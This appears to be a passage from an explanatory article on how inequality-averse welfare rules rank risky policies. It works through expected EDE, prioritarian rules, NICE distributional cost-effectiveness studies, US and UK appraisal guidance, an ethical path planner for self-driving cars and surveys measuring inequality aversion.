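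### The case for the expected EDE

In the table, the expected EDE favours the drug over the split gamble and the joint gamble over the drug. Fleurbaey proves that it is the only kind of rule that satisfies three conditions, apart from cases that are too close to call unless the ranking is also continuous:

- The rule satisfies dominance.
- If everyone gains and there is no risk, the change is an improvement.
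- If everyone is sure to share the same fate, the planner follows their common expected well-being.

The proof replaces each possible outcome with its EDE. By dominance, this does not change how good the option is. In each outcome, everyone now has the same level of well-being, so by the third condition the planner must rank options by the average of those levels across outcomes. The utilitarian sum also meets the conditions, because its EDE is the mean.

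An inequality-averse planner who uses the expected EDE gives up separability, so the planner's choice can depend on people it doesn't affect. Suppose the planner must choose for Omar between a certain life of 51 years and an even chance of 25 or 81, and Lena, the only other person, has already died. If she died at 36, the expected EDE is 43.25 for the gamble and 43.17 for the certain life, so the gamble is better. If she died at 81, the figures are 65.00 and 65.14, so the certain life is better. It seems strange for Omar's treatment to depend on how long Lena lived. The planner could leave out the dead, but the ranking of the same options might then change whenever somebody died.

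It is hard to repair this fault. Suppose we also require that if some people share a risk that is good for all of them, and nobody else is affected, it is an improvement. Consider three options:

- Omar and Lena each have 40 years for certain.
- Omar has an even chance of 81 years or 1, and Lena has 40 for certain.
- They share an even chance of 59 years each or 19 each.

Omar's gamble raises his expected lifespan from 40 to 41 without affecting Lena, so it is better than 40 years each. The shared gamble lowers both expected lifespans to 39, so it is worse than 40 years each, and thus worse than Omar's gamble. But the sum of square roots is higher under the shared gamble however the coin lands (15.36 against 15.32 on heads, and 8.72 against 7.32 on tails), so by dominance the shared gamble must be better. Fleurbaey proves that only weighted utilitarian rankings avoid this kind of contradiction.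 *Inequality aversion and separability in social risk evaluation* (2013) imposes a weaker requirement, that an expected EDE ignore the well-being of the dead. Only utilitarianism and one multiplicative form meet it, and the multiplicative form permits inequality aversion only if people's well-being stays within certain limits.

Fleurbaey replies that it may be reasonable to worry about future generations being worse off than their ancestors, much as advocates of sustainability do. This reply applies better to climate policy than to Omar's choice of treatment.

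| Rule | Pareto for chances | Dominance | Separability | Consistency over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ex ante prioritarian | Yes | No | Yes | Only if lost chances still count |
| Ex post prioritarian | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Expected EDE | Only if everyone shares the same fate | Yes | No | Only if the dead still count |

Adler narrowly prefers the ex post prioritarian rule to the expected EDE because a regulator can apply it without knowing about unaffected people or how people's risks are correlated. This is a strong practical reason when a policy affects a few people in a large population, but a weaker one when a whole population shares a risk, as in a pandemic, because the rule's excessive caution matters most then.

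### Equal risks and catastrophes

The decision analyst Ralph Keeney found another conflict, between spreading risks equally and avoiding many deaths at once. His *Equity and Public Risk* (1980) considers a planner who scores outcomes by the number of deaths and prefers more equal individual risks. Suppose that two people face independent risks p and q, and that u(k) is the score for k deaths. The expected score is

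u(0) + (p + q) × [u(1) − u(0)] + pq × [u(0) − 2u(1) + u(2)]

If the planner makes the risks more equal without changing their total, the only term that changes is the product pq, which rises. The planner favors more equal risks only if the last bracket is positive, meaning that the planner prefers an equal chance of zero or two deaths to one certain death. A planner who is averse to catastrophes prefers the one certain death.

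Replacing Omar and Lena's risks of 1 and 0 with independent risks of one half each creates a 25 per cent chance that both die and a 25 per cent chance that neither does. According to *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk* (1982), Keeney's result implies that a planner who prefers equal risks in a population of N people must prefer exposing each person to an independent risk of 1/N over the certain death of one person whom nobody can yet identify.

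That implication is odd, because an unidentified victim's death already gives everyone the same risk. It follows because Keeney's planner considers only the number of deaths, and so can't distinguish the split gamble from the named death. Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich point out in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* that Keeney also assumed independent risks. If a planner can link people's risks, as a lottery does, equal chances needn't make catastrophes more likely. For example, replacing the named death with the split gamble equalises the risks without any chance of killing two people.

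The expected EDE does favour concentrating deaths in the same event. It is 49 years for the split gamble, 51 for independent risks of one half, and 53 for the joint gamble. Removing the hazard would give both people 81 years, so removing it is worth most when it is certain that exactly one of them will die. Fleurbaey accepts this, and suspects that people fear catastrophes because they imagine harm to later generations, whom the planner should already have counted.

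*Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) gives one example in favor of separating people who face a risk and one in favor of keeping them together. The American President and Vice President travel separately so that one crash can't kill both. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that a family of four should share a plane if one of four planes is defective, because separate flights would make bereavement almost certain. Both choices depend on how a death affects the people left behind.

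Rheinberger and Treich also discuss a comparison by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. One hazard has a one-in-a-million chance of killing 200 million people, another has an even chance of killing 400, and a third is certain to kill 200. Sunstein would address the first hazard before the others, because losing most of the American population would be far more than a million times as bad as losing 200 people. If so, the survivors' losses should be counted in the outcomes, and even a utilitarian will then give that hazard priority. A further penalty for large numbers of deaths would need a separate justification, and most of the surveys that Rheinberger and Treich reviewed did not find support for such a penalty.

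Keeney and Winkler's *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks* (1985) puts the number of deaths and the fairness of both the process and the result into one objective. Fleurbaey objects to rules that mix ex ante and ex post criteria because they have the drawbacks of both.

### The social value of reducing a risk

Regulators rarely choose between certain death and a coin toss. More often, they decide whose small risk to reduce. Adler calls the gain in social welfare per unit of reduction in one person's current risk of death the social value of risk reduction. If D is a person's lifetime well-being if they die now, the formulas are

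utilitarian value = expected well-being if they survive − D

ex post prioritarian value = expected g(well-being) if they survive − g(D)

ex ante prioritarian value = utilitarian value × slope of g at their expected well-being

For Omar, the utilitarian value is 81 − 25 = 56 and the ex post prioritarian value is 9 − 5 = 4, whatever his current risk. The ex ante prioritarian value is 3.1 if his risk is close to zero, 3.8 if it is one half, and 5.6 if he is almost certain to die. Under the ex ante rule, a small reduction in risk therefore counts 80 per cent more for someone close to certain death than for someone who is almost safe. Higher risks later in life, however, lower the utilitarian and ex post values, because surviving the present danger then brings fewer expected years.

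Adler reports a simulation of 25 groups of Americans, defined by five ages and five income levels. It uses death rates from a US life table, adjusted for income, and measures lifetime well-being by summing the logarithm of each year's income. The prioritarian function is a power function with an inequality aversion of 2. The table also includes the value of a statistical life, the rate at which a person would trade money for a small reduction in risk, which benefit–cost analysts use. Each row sets the value for a poor 60-year-old at 1.

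| Measure | Age 20, low income | Age 20, top income | Age 60, low income | Age 60, top income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian value | 2.8 | 5.7 | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| Ex post prioritarian value | 9.1 | 5.4 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Value of a statistical life | 2.8 | 44.6 | 1.0 | 18.4 |

Young people have more years to gain, so all three values fall with age. The prioritarian value falls fastest because someone who dies at 20 has also had a much shorter life than someone who dies at 60. Income has opposing effects on the prioritarian value. An extra year brings more well-being to a rich person, but a poor person has less well-being over a lifetime and so gets more priority. Here that priority outweighs the rich person's larger gain, although it might not with a less concave function. The value of a statistical life rises steeply with income because money matters less to the rich, so they will pay more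 for safety.

These differences affect how much a regulator should spend. Suppose a policy reduces risk by an average of 1 in 100,000, the benefits go to the poorest people, and everyone pays the same share of their income. In the simulation, the policy is worthwhile up to an average cost of $51 per person under the utilitarian sum, $201 under the ex post prioritarian sum and $15 under benefit–cost analysis.

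Both prioritarian rules also support what philosophers call the fair innings principle. Suppose a drug would give ten more years to either a 20-year-old or a 70-year-old. If each year counts equally, a utilitarian is indifferent. With the square root, the gain is 1.01 for the younger patient and 0.58 for the older one. Adler and three co-authors proved that, compared with utilitarianism, both prioritarian rules always give relatively more weight to the younger of two otherwise similar people. Prioritarian values also depend on how well a person's life has gone so far, including past income, so a regulator who uses them needs to know about the person's past as well as what they stand to gain.

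### Uncertain treatments

Hammitt (2022), in *Prevention, Treatment, and Palliative Care*, compares three ways to help someone who may fall ill: making the illness less likely, less deadly or less severe. Under both the utilitarian and ex ante prioritarian rules, the best option for a given person is always the one that raises that person's expected well-being most. Under the ex post prioritarian rule, a different option can be best.

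Suppose Omar has a 10 per cent chance of an illness that kills half its victims and leaves the rest with a well-being of 53. Cutting either the death rate or the severity by one percentage point raises his expected well-being by the same amount. Under the ex post rule, cutting the death rate is worth about a fifth more than cutting the severity, because it helps him where he would otherwise die with a well-being of only 25.

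Uncertainty can also change which patient a hospital should treat. Suppose patient A has 16 years of life without treatment and B has 49. Treatment would give A 10 more years or B 16 more. With the square root, A's gain is worth 1.10 and B's 1.06, so the planner treats A. Now suppose A's treatment is equally likely to add 20 years or nothing. A's gain stays at 1.10 under the ex ante rule but falls to 1.00 under the ex post rule, so the ex post planner treats B. Maximizing the expected EDE also switches the choice from A to B.

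Uncertainty about the illness has the opposite effect in this example. If A would live either 7 or 25 years without treatment, and treatment would certainly add 10 years, A's gain under the ex post rule rises to 1.20. The extra years are worth more if A would otherwise die at 7, and this outweighs their lower value if A would otherwise live to 25.

In these calculations, the same curve determines both how much priority A gets for being worse off and how much A loses because the treatment is a gamble. But a planner might want to help the worse-off without being so cautious about uncertain treatments. In *Priority Setting in Health Care*, Echazu and Nocetti (2013) therefore use a welfare function that separates aversion to risk from aversion to inequality. They find that uncertainty about severity or effectiveness may then change the best allocation of health care very differently than in the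 standard model.

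## How often do the objectives recommend different policies in practice?

In published studies of pollution and health care, the policies with the largest total benefit usually reduce inequality as well. Invented examples, like that of the three patients, use numbers that put the objectives in conflict, so they can't show how often a real planner would face such a conflict. Applied studies are a better guide, but some of the agreement in them results from the researchers' assumptions about who gains and who loses, and few identify the best policy under each objective from the same set of options.

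### Power plants and city air

In *Quantifying the Efficiency and Equity Implications of Power Plant Air Pollution Control*, Levy, Wilson and Zwack (2007) compared ways of dividing a 75 per cent cut in emissions of sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides and fine particles among 425 American power plants. They studied 16 specified plans and 20 randomly generated ones. Some of the specified plans were simple policies, such as the same percentage cut at every plant. Others were deliberately extreme, such as closing plants one by one, starting with those whose sulphur dioxide did the most harm per ton, until emissions had fallen far enough.

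Levy and his co-authors used a model of how pollution spreads to estimate the level of fine particles in each county under each plan. They assumed that death rates rise by 6 per cent for every extra 10 micrograms of particles per cubic metre. They then calculated how many deaths each plan would prevent and how much it would lower the Atkinson index of the risk of death from particles, with ε set to 0.75.

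The plans would prevent between about 17,000 and 21,000 deaths a year. All but two were worse than some other plan on both deaths and inequality. The plan that prevented the most deaths first closed the plants with the greatest health benefit per ton of sulphur dioxide. The plan that reduced inequality most first closed the plants in the most polluted areas. A planner who minimises deaths would therefore choose a different plan from one who minimises the inequality index, but both would reject the other 34, including the equal percentage cut, which might sound the fairest.

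The two aims were so close because the plants whose sulphur dioxide reaches the most people tend to be where the air is already bad. This overlap is weaker for nitrogen oxides. The best plans changed when the analysis covered one pollutant at a time, but not when ε varied from 0.25 to 3. The study used the income form of the Atkinson index, which is flawed for harms, but the Gini coefficient gave the same two plans.

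The best plan prevented only 22 per cent more deaths than the worst. A 75 per cent cut requires action at many plants under any plan, so the plans that the objectives recommend could probably differ more if the cut were smaller. The study also left out each plan's costs and compared counties rather than racial or income groups.

The choice of what to measure mattered much more than the choice of inequality index. When Levy and colleagues calculated the inequality of the benefits, instead of the change in the inequality of risk, the plans that had seemed most equal became the least equal. For example, suppose two counties have risks of 4 and 12, and two plans each remove 6 units of risk. The first plan cuts the risk in each county by 3, leaving 1 and 9. This divides the benefits equally but raises the Gini coefficient of risk from 0.25 to 0.40. The second plan gives most of its benefit to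 the county at higher risk, leaving 3 and 7, and lowers the coefficient to 0.20. Levy and colleagues reject the calculation based on benefits because it ignores how much risk people faced to begin with.

*Maximizing health benefits and minimizing inequality* compared two strategies for Detroit and found that the same one did better on both objectives. The strategy designed around local health risks produced about twice the health benefit of the traditional one and left less inequality in the risks of death and of hospital admission for asthma. It cost less than 20 per cent more, so a planner who valued only total health would also have chosen it if that extra cost was acceptable. With only two strategies to compare, there was little chance for the objectives to conflict.

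### Treatments and public health in England

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises on which treatments the National Health Service (NHS) in England should fund. In *Aggregate Distributional Cost-Effectiveness Analysis of Health Technologies*, Love-Koh, Cookson and colleagues (2019) studied 27 treatments, mostly drugs, that NICE recommended between 2012 and 2014. They divided people into fifths by how deprived their neighbourhoods were, and used hospital records to estimate how much of each treatment's benefit would go to each fifth.

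Because the NHS has a limited budget, paying for a new treatment means giving up other care. Love-Koh and colleagues assumed that the NHS loses one quality-adjusted life year (QALY) for every £12,936 it spends on a new treatment. They subtracted these losses from the treatment's benefits to find its effect on total health and on the gap in lifetime health between the healthiest and least healthy.

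*Evaluation of Intervention Impact on Health Inequality for Resource Allocation* (Griffin, Love-Koh and colleagues, 2019) applied the same method to 134 public-health interventions that NICE had considered, using a figure of £20,000 per QALY. The table shows the results of both studies. The middle column shows the results for the 27 treatments when the analysis is repeated assuming higher costs, because manufacturers supplied the original estimates and independent reviewers usually find a higher cost per QALY than manufacturers do.

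| Effect on total health and equality | 27 treatments | 27 treatments, higher costs | 134 public-health interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improves both | 14 | 6 | 70 |
| Improves one and worsens the other | 5 | 6 | 21 |
| Worsens both | 8 | 15 | 43 |

Using the original cost estimates, total health and equality conflicted for about one in six interventions across the two studies. Five of the 27 treatments had this conflict, and all five increased both total health and inequality.

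Love-Koh and colleagues also calculated each treatment's effect on the EDE, using an ε of 10.95 from a survey of the English public. At that value, a QALY for the poorest fifth counts about seven times as much as one for the richest fifth. Even so, the EDE rose for all 19 treatments that increased total health and fell for all 8 that reduced it. A planner accepting or rejecting each treatment would therefore have made the same 27 decisions under either objective.

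The order of the treatments did change, as these examples show.

| Treatment | Change in total health (QALYs) | Change in EDE (QALYs for the whole population) |
|---|---|---|
| Apixaban, for atrial fibrillation | 62,745 | 57,477 |
| Boceprevir, for hepatitis C | 12,109 | 16,927 |
| Dabigatran, for atrial fibrillation | 10,834 | 8,979 |
| Denosumab, for bone cancer | 9,661 | 11,147 |
| Telaprevir, for hepatitis C | 2,248 | 4,728 |

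If the NHS could introduce either dabigatran or denosumab but not both, a planner who maximised total health would choose dabigatran, and one who maximised the EDE would choose denosumab. Telaprevir treats hepatitis C, which is much more common in deprived areas, so it is more than twice as valuable under the EDE as under total health. The EDE reduces the value of apixaban and dabigatran because atrial fibrillation, the condition they are used for, affects all five groups about equally, while the care that the NHS gives up to fund them would have gone disproportionately to poorer people.

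A rough calculation suggests why the yes-or-no decisions stayed the same. Suppose the weight on a QALY falls in even steps from 7 for the most deprived fifth to 1 for the least deprived. On average, the most deprived fifth got 23 per cent of a treatment's benefits and bore 26 per cent of the losses, while the least deprived got 16 per cent of the benefits and bore 14 per cent of the losses. If the shares for the groups in between also change in even steps, such a treatment must provide at least about 4 per cent more health than it displaces to raise weighted health. For a disease that is equally common in every group, the threshold is about 11 per cent. The two objectives therefore disagree only about treatments that provide slightly more health than they displace. The closest to this in the sample was telaprevir, which provides 15 per cent more.

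### How the assumptions create agreement

The eight treatments that worsened both health and equality did so partly because the study assumed that the most deprived fifth of the population loses more than the least deprived fifth when the NHS gives up other care. Suppose an expensive drug provides 100 QALYs but displaces 150. With the study's average shares, the most deprived fifth gains 23 QALYs and loses 39, while the least deprived fifth gains 16 and loses 21. The most deprived fifth ends up 16 QALYs worse off and the least deprived only 5, so inequality rises.

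If the losses instead fall equally on all five groups, at 30 QALYs each, the most deprived fifth ends up about 7 QALYs worse off and the least deprived fifth about 14, so inequality falls. The drug then presents a trade-off between total health and equality instead of worsening both, though nothing about the drug or its patients has changed. A count of how often the objectives conflict therefore depends on evidence about the displaced care, whose effects are harder to trace than the benefits of the new treatment.

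Love-Koh and colleagues also assumed that everyone who needed a treatment would get it, and that rich and poor patients would gain equally from it. Both assumptions leave out possible sources of conflict between raising total health and reducing inequality. If wealthier patients are better at getting referrals or more likely to complete a course of treatment, a drug can raise total health and widen the health gap even when the disease is more common among the poor. Screening has the same problem because people must choose to attend. Partly for this reason, Asaria, Griffin and Cookson (2015) use bowel cancer screening as their example in *Distributional Cost-Effectiveness Analysis*, comparing different ways of running the same national programme.

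The public-health results also depend on optimistic assumptions. If everyone eligible took part in all the interventions NICE recommended, the population would gain 23.3 million QALYs, and the gap in lifetime health would fall from 13.78 to 13.34 QALYs. Griffin and colleagues value the health gain and the smaller gap together at 28.7 million QALYs, so the reduction in inequality adds nearly a quarter to the programme's value. But for interventions aimed at disadvantaged groups, they assumed that the most deprived fifth would receive all the benefits, which makes agreement between the two aims more likely.

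The choice of interventions can have the same effect. *Cost-effectiveness and equity impact of complex primary care interventions for disadvantaged populations* found that most of the cost-effective interventions it examined also reduced inequality. All the interventions it examined were meant for disadvantaged people, so this finding is weaker evidence about health care in general than the results for the 27 treatments.

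### What official guidance requires

NICE now considers inequality but does not maximise an inequality-averse welfare function. Under the *Modular update* to its manual, a committee can accept a higher cost per QALY than usual if robust evidence shows that a treatment would substantially affect health inequalities, but it must also consider what care the NHS would give up. NICE's *Support document* (2025) tells companies not to apply inequality aversion weights to QALYs. It tells them to assume in their main analysis that the losses from displaced care fall equally on all five deprivation groups. They are also told to test the effect of giving the most deprived fifth 22 or 24 per cent of those losses.

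Adjusting the cost limit has some appeal because it affects only treatments close to the limit, which are the ones where maximising total health and maximising weighted health lead to different recommendations. But the guidance leaves the size of the adjustment to the committee's judgement, whereas explicit weights would determine it. With the weights in the calculation above and an equal division of losses, a limit of £20,000 per QALY would rise to about £21,400 for a treatment with the average pattern of benefits. It would rise to about £24,000 for the treatment in the sample that most favoured deprived areas, giving the most deprived fifth 3.4 times as much benefit as the least deprived fifth.

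NICE has had few opportunities to use the new rules. NICE's *Monitoring and implementation of the health inequalities modular update* (2026) reports that between May 2025 and July 2026, committees published their views on only two company submissions with numerical evidence about inequality. The first was for pembrolizumab for cervical cancer, which is more common and more deadly in deprived areas. The committee saw several weaknesses in the analysis but agreed that the drug could reduce inequalities, and that this could count when it set the acceptable cost. The second was for zanidatamab for cancer of the bile ducts. The committee judged its effect on inequality negligible because few patients were eligible and eligibility varied little with deprivation. NICE had expected few submissions because it intended the rules for exceptional cases.

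The US government officially supported weighting only briefly. The 2023 revision of Circular A-4, the main federal guide to analysing regulations, let agencies weight costs and benefits by the marginal utility of income, the extra well-being a person gets from one more dollar (Fraas, Graham and colleagues, 2025, *Improving Distributional Analysis in Regulatory Evaluation*). The Office of Management and Budget withdrew the revision in February 2025 and restored the 2003 version (*Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4*).

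These weights are utilitarian, since they only convert dollars into well-being, but they can still change a decision. A rule that costs richer households $100 and gives poorer households $60 fails an unweighted test, but passes if a dollar brings the poorer households twice as much well-being. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth brief *Distributional weighting in benefit cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025) points out that researchers know little about the marginal utility of income outside a certain range, so the income thresholds used in weighting are arbitrary. Its author worked at the Food and Drug Administration in 2024 on the first weighted analysis to appear in the Federal Register. In the author's own analyses, using such thresholds has in some cases clearly changed the weighted result, mostly where a policy's costs or benefits fell mainly on the richest or poorest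 people.

The British government has moved in the opposite direction from the American one. Dunton (2026), in *Treasury unveils streamlined Green Book guidance*, reports that a new edition of the Green Book, which tells government departments how to appraise spending, was published in February 2026. Civil Service World's *Shorter, better, fairer, stronger* says the new edition encourages distributional weighting more strongly where it is relevant. HM Treasury's *New Green Book to ensure that investment in all parts* says departments must not treat the ratio of benefits to costs as a simple pass or fail test. So even a department that calculates weighted totals does not have to choose the project with the highest one.

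### Self-driving cars

The software that steers a self-driving car also distributes risk. Moving out to give a cyclist more room may bring the car closer to oncoming traffic. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, built a planner that considers many possible paths and estimates the risk that each would create for every road user. Risk here is the probability of a collision multiplied by the expected harm, on a scale from 0 to 1. The planner then chooses the path with the lowest cost. The part of the cost that concerns risk is

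w₁ × mean risk + w₂ × average gap in risk between pairs + w₃ × (greatest harm)^γ − w₁ × responsibility discount

The greatest harm is the worst injury anyone could suffer, however unlikely, and γ is a number of at least 1 that reduces its influence. The responsibility discount gives less weight to people who create the danger themselves, for example by breaking traffic rules. In ordinary driving, the planner also counts travel time and comfort. If every path would exceed a maximum acceptable risk or lead to a collision, the planner counts only risk.

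Geisslinger and colleagues tested the ethical planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, with equal weights on the principles and without the responsibility discount. They compared it with a selfish planner, which minimises the risk to its own car, and a standard planner, which ignores risk. Across the 100 highest risks for each group of road users, the ethical and selfish planners both made every group safer than the standard one did. The car's passengers faced about the same risk under the ethical planner as under the selfish one, while pedestrians and cyclists faced much less. The simulated accidents mostly fitted this pattern, but the total harm to people outside the car was similar under the ethical and selfish planners. There were too few accidents to say much about the difference.

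The experiment doesn't show whether, or how often, concern for equality changed a decision. A planner that minimised mean risk alone would also protect cyclists better than a selfish one, because it would count their risks. Isolating the effect of the equality term would require running the same scenarios with that planner. Suppose one path gives the car a risk of 4 and a cyclist a risk of 6, while another gives them risks of 1 and 8. A planner that minimises mean risk takes the second path. A planner that adds a quarter of the gap between the two risks to the mean takes the first, which scores 5.5 against 6.25 for the second.

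Equal weights also allow levelling down. If two road users have risks of 1 and 5, the mean is 3 and the gap is 4, for a total of 7. If both have a risk of 6, the mean is 6 and the gap is zero, for a total of 6. The planner would therefore choose to put both in more danger if the other terms stayed the same. In a group of any size, lowering the safest person's risk raises the average gap by twice as much as it lowers the mean. The weight on the gap must therefore be less than half the weight on the mean to satisfy the strong Pareto principle for risks. Geisslinger and colleagues offer their weights only as an example and want the public to help set them, so this limit would usefully constrain that choice.

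### Choosing who gets help

Agencies with too little money to help everyone often help the people who would otherwise fare worst, but they could instead help those who would gain most. In *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, Sharma and Wilder (2025) compared these two policies using data from five randomised trials. The trials tested grants to very poor families in India, job training in the United States, smaller school classes in Tennessee, acupuncture for headaches, and a liquorice gargle for sore throats after surgery.

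Sharma and Wilder scored each policy by the plain utilitarian average, by a measure that gave more weight to people in greater need, and by Nash welfare, which is the product of people's outcomes.

With the information the trials collected, the choice of objective mattered less than the difficulty of predicting who would benefit. The class-size trial was the only one in which helping those with the largest predicted gains produced a clearly higher average outcome than helping the neediest. In most of the trials, people in greater need seemed to gain more, but the estimates were too uncertain to be sure. In the job-training trial, need made almost no difference to how much people gained.

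Sharma and Wilder simulated better predictions by giving their model part of the results in advance. Targeting by benefit then gave a significantly higher utilitarian average than targeting by need in all five trials. They also biased the predictions by removing up to 40 per cent of the data, to imitate an agency that has no randomised trial. Targeting by benefit remained at least as good as targeting by need under the utilitarian average. Under Nash welfare, the result reversed only for the Indian grants, and only when the bias was severe.

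The weighted average shows how strongly an agency would have to favour the needy for its choice to change. When Sharma and Wilder removed 10 per cent of the Indian data, targeting by need did better only if a family at the 75th percentile of need counted about 70 times as much as one at the 25th. When they removed 40 per cent, it did better without any extra weight. So even a purely utilitarian agency might reasonably help the neediest families when it can't trust its estimates of benefit.

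However, scoring the same two policies under each objective doesn't show whom a planner would help by maximising that objective. Suppose a grant would raise one family's spending from 100 to 120 and another's from 400 to 460. The utilitarian sum rises more if the second family gets the grant, because it gains 60 instead of 20. Nash welfare rises more if the first family gets it, because its spending grows by 20 per cent instead of 15. A planner using Nash welfare should therefore rank families by proportional gain, which neither policy does. The trials may contain many such pairs, which the study would not detect. The learning method of Pardeshi and colleagues could help with such comparisons, since it can maximise power-family, Kolm–Pollak or Gini objectives. Their own experiments mostly measure how much welfare is lost while the planner is still learning who benefits. This loss was greatest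 when the number of items was neither very small nor close to the number of people.

### How much total welfare can fairness cost?

None of these studies found that concern for the worse-off required a very large sacrifice in total benefit, but it can in other situations. Suppose a mobile clinic can spend each day either in a town, where it treats five patients at once, or with one of four patients who live alone in the hills. Each patient's outcome is the share of days on which they get treatment.

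A utilitarian planner always sends the clinic to the town, for a total of 5. Under maximin, the clinic spends a fifth of its days in the town and a fifth with each of the four other patients. Everyone then has 0.2, and the total is 1.8, which is 64 per cent below the utilitarian total. The sum of logarithms is highest when the clinic spends five-ninths of its days in the town and a ninth with each of the others. The total is then 3.2, which is 36 per cent below the utilitarian total.

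In 2011, Dimitris Bertsimas, Vivek Farias and Nikolaos Trichakis proved limits on such losses. Their result covers cases where everyone's best attainable outcome is the same and the planner can mix options, for example by dividing up the clinic's time. With n people, the largest possible losses, as shares of the highest total, are

maximin: 1 − 4n/(n + 1)²

sum of logarithms: 1 − (2√n − 1)/n

| Number of people | Largest loss under maximin | Largest loss under the sum of logarithms |
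|---|---|---|
| 4 | 36% | 25% |
| 9 | 64% | 44% |
| 25 | 85% | 64% |
| 100 | 96% | 81% |

The maximin limit has a short proof. Let everyone's best attainable outcome be 1, and let T be the highest possible total. Suppose the planner spends a share m of the time on the option with the highest total, and the rest on individuals' own best options, in the amounts needed to bring everyone up to m. The people together need nm, of which the option with the highest total provides mT. The remaining time, 1 − m, must provide the rest, so

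nm − mT = 1 − m

and m = 1/(n + 1 − T). Maximin guarantees everyone at least this much, so its total is at least n/(n + 1 − T). As a share of T, this is smallest when T is (n + 1)/2, where it equals 4n/(n + 1)². For the clinic, n is 9 and T is 5, which is exactly the worst case.

These losses grow with the number of people but never reach the whole total. Minimising the Gini coefficient, however, can lose all of it, as in the example of Ann and Ben's lamp and chair.

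The objectives conflict at the clinic because the worst-off patients gain the least from the same resources, and the conflict disappears when they gain the most. Suppose three patients have 2, 6 and 13 years to live, and a single treatment would add three years for the first, two for the second or one for the third. Treating the first patient gives the largest total years of life, the largest sum of logarithms, the best outcome for the worst-off and the lowest Gini coefficient.

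If the worst-off person also gains most from each pound, a prioritarian planner helps that person first, whatever concave function the planner uses. As long as the help does not lift them above the next person, it also produces a higher Lorenz curve than helping anybody else would, so inequality is lowest under this policy on every index that satisfies the transfer principle.

If the gains were reversed, so that treatment gave the first patient one year, the second two and the third three, a utilitarian would treat the third patient, while a planner who uses the sum of logarithms, maximin or the Gini coefficient would treat the first. The power-plant study resembled the case where all the objectives agree, because cleaning up the dirtiest areas also protected many people per ton. A regulator deciding whether to clean up a remote valley with very bad air and few inhabitants would face a choice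 more like the clinic's with the gains reversed.

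## How much inequality aversion do people show, and can it settle the choice?

When the objectives conflict, as they do for the mobile clinic, the recommendation can depend on the inequality aversion parameter, ε. Researchers have tried to measure ε by asking the public to choose between a larger total shared unequally and a smaller total shared more equally. Their estimates vary widely. Among the four options for three patients, most estimates between 0.8 and 3.5 favour Q (4, 6, 9), while those above 9 favour R (5, 5, 5).

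### From answers to a number

The estimate of 10.95 that Love-Koh and colleagues used for English treatments comes from *Eliciting the Level of Health Inequality Aversion in England* (Robson, Asaria and colleagues, 2016) and is based on online answers from 244 people. In the questionnaire, the poorest fifth of people could expect 62 years in full health and the richest fifth 74. Respondents chose seven times between two programmes. Programme A always added three years for the poorest and seven for the richest, for totals of 65 and 81. Programme B always added three years for the richest, but its gain for the poorest fell from eight years in the first choice to seven in the second, and so on down to two.

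The median respondent chose B as long as it added at least four years for the poorest, and switched to A when it added three. Robson and colleagues assumed that this person would be indifferent at the midpoint, 3.5 years, where B gives (65.5, 77). Under the power family, indifference means that

65^(1−ε) + 81^(1−ε) = 65.5^(1−ε) + 77^(1−ε)

The solution is an ε of 10.95. With starting levels of 62 and 74, gains to the poorest fifth get about seven times the weight, which is (74/62)^10.95.

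This figure is less precise than it looks. The median respondent's answers fit any ε above about 7.4, and 10.95 depends on the choice of midpoint. The answers set no upper limit on ε because when B adds only three years for the poorest, it leaves them as well off as A does and leaves the richest four years worse off. Anyone with a finite ε must then prefer A. A planner who follows a different rule, counting the worse-off group eight times as much as the better-off one, would also be indifferent at the same point.

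### Cancer risks and incomes

For *Preferences for Equality in Environmental Outcomes* (2016), Cropper, Krupnick and Raich surveyed 913 Americans online about pollution in an imaginary state with two identical regions. One clean-up programme would leave cancer risks of 1 case per 1,000 residents in one region and 9 in the other. The other programme would give both regions the same risk, at first 5 per 1,000. The survey then raised this equal risk for respondents who chose it and lowered it for those who didn't. Someone who accepts an equal risk of 7 but rejects 8 has an equally distributed equivalent of about 7.5. The power formula for harms, which changes the sign of the parameter, then gives an ε of 2.8.

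About 15 per cent of respondents had an equivalent below 5, so they preferred the unequal risks even when the average was the same. Another 56 per cent had an equivalent between 5 and 9. The remaining 29 per cent chose equal risks at every level on offer. Without this last group, the mean was 6.1, which corresponds to accepting a 22 per cent rise in average risk to make risks equal. The median for the whole sample was 7.5, a rise of 50 per cent.

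The same people showed much less aversion to unequal incomes. Cropper and her co-authors asked them whether they would take $1,000 from each household in the top 40 per cent to give $1,000 to each household in the bottom 40 per cent. They repeated the question to those who agreed, lowering the amount each poorer household would receive in steps to $100. About 41 per cent refused even when no money was lost, while 16 per cent still agreed when only $100 arrived. The mean acceptable loss was 32 per cent, which corresponds to an ε of 0.21. At that value, Americans would give up only 5 per cent of average income to make incomes equal.

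The contrast is partly due to the different distributions. For incomes of 1 and 9, an ε of 0.21 gives 8 per cent instead of 5. A bigger problem is that the income question involves taking money from people who already have it. Someone may refuse because they believe households have a right to their earnings, and still think equal incomes would be better. Political views strongly predicted the answers, with 88 per cent of extremely liberal respondents accepting the transfer without losses, against 16 per cent of extremely conservative ones. Political views did not predict how averse people were to unequal health risks once Cropper and her co-authors controlled for other characteristics.

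The sample was also unrepresentative, since only 34 per cent were men and 61 per cent had degrees. Another method reverses the comparison between health and income. Costa-Font and Cowell (2025), in *Specific egalitarianism?*, surveyed people in England, partly by asking them to choose a society for an imaginary grandchild without knowing the grandchild's place in it. They report an average ε of about 0.8 for health and between 0.8 and 1.5 for income. The grandchild question removes self-interest, but someone who dislikes risk to the grandchild may choose the more equal society without caring about equality.

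### Ill health or poverty?

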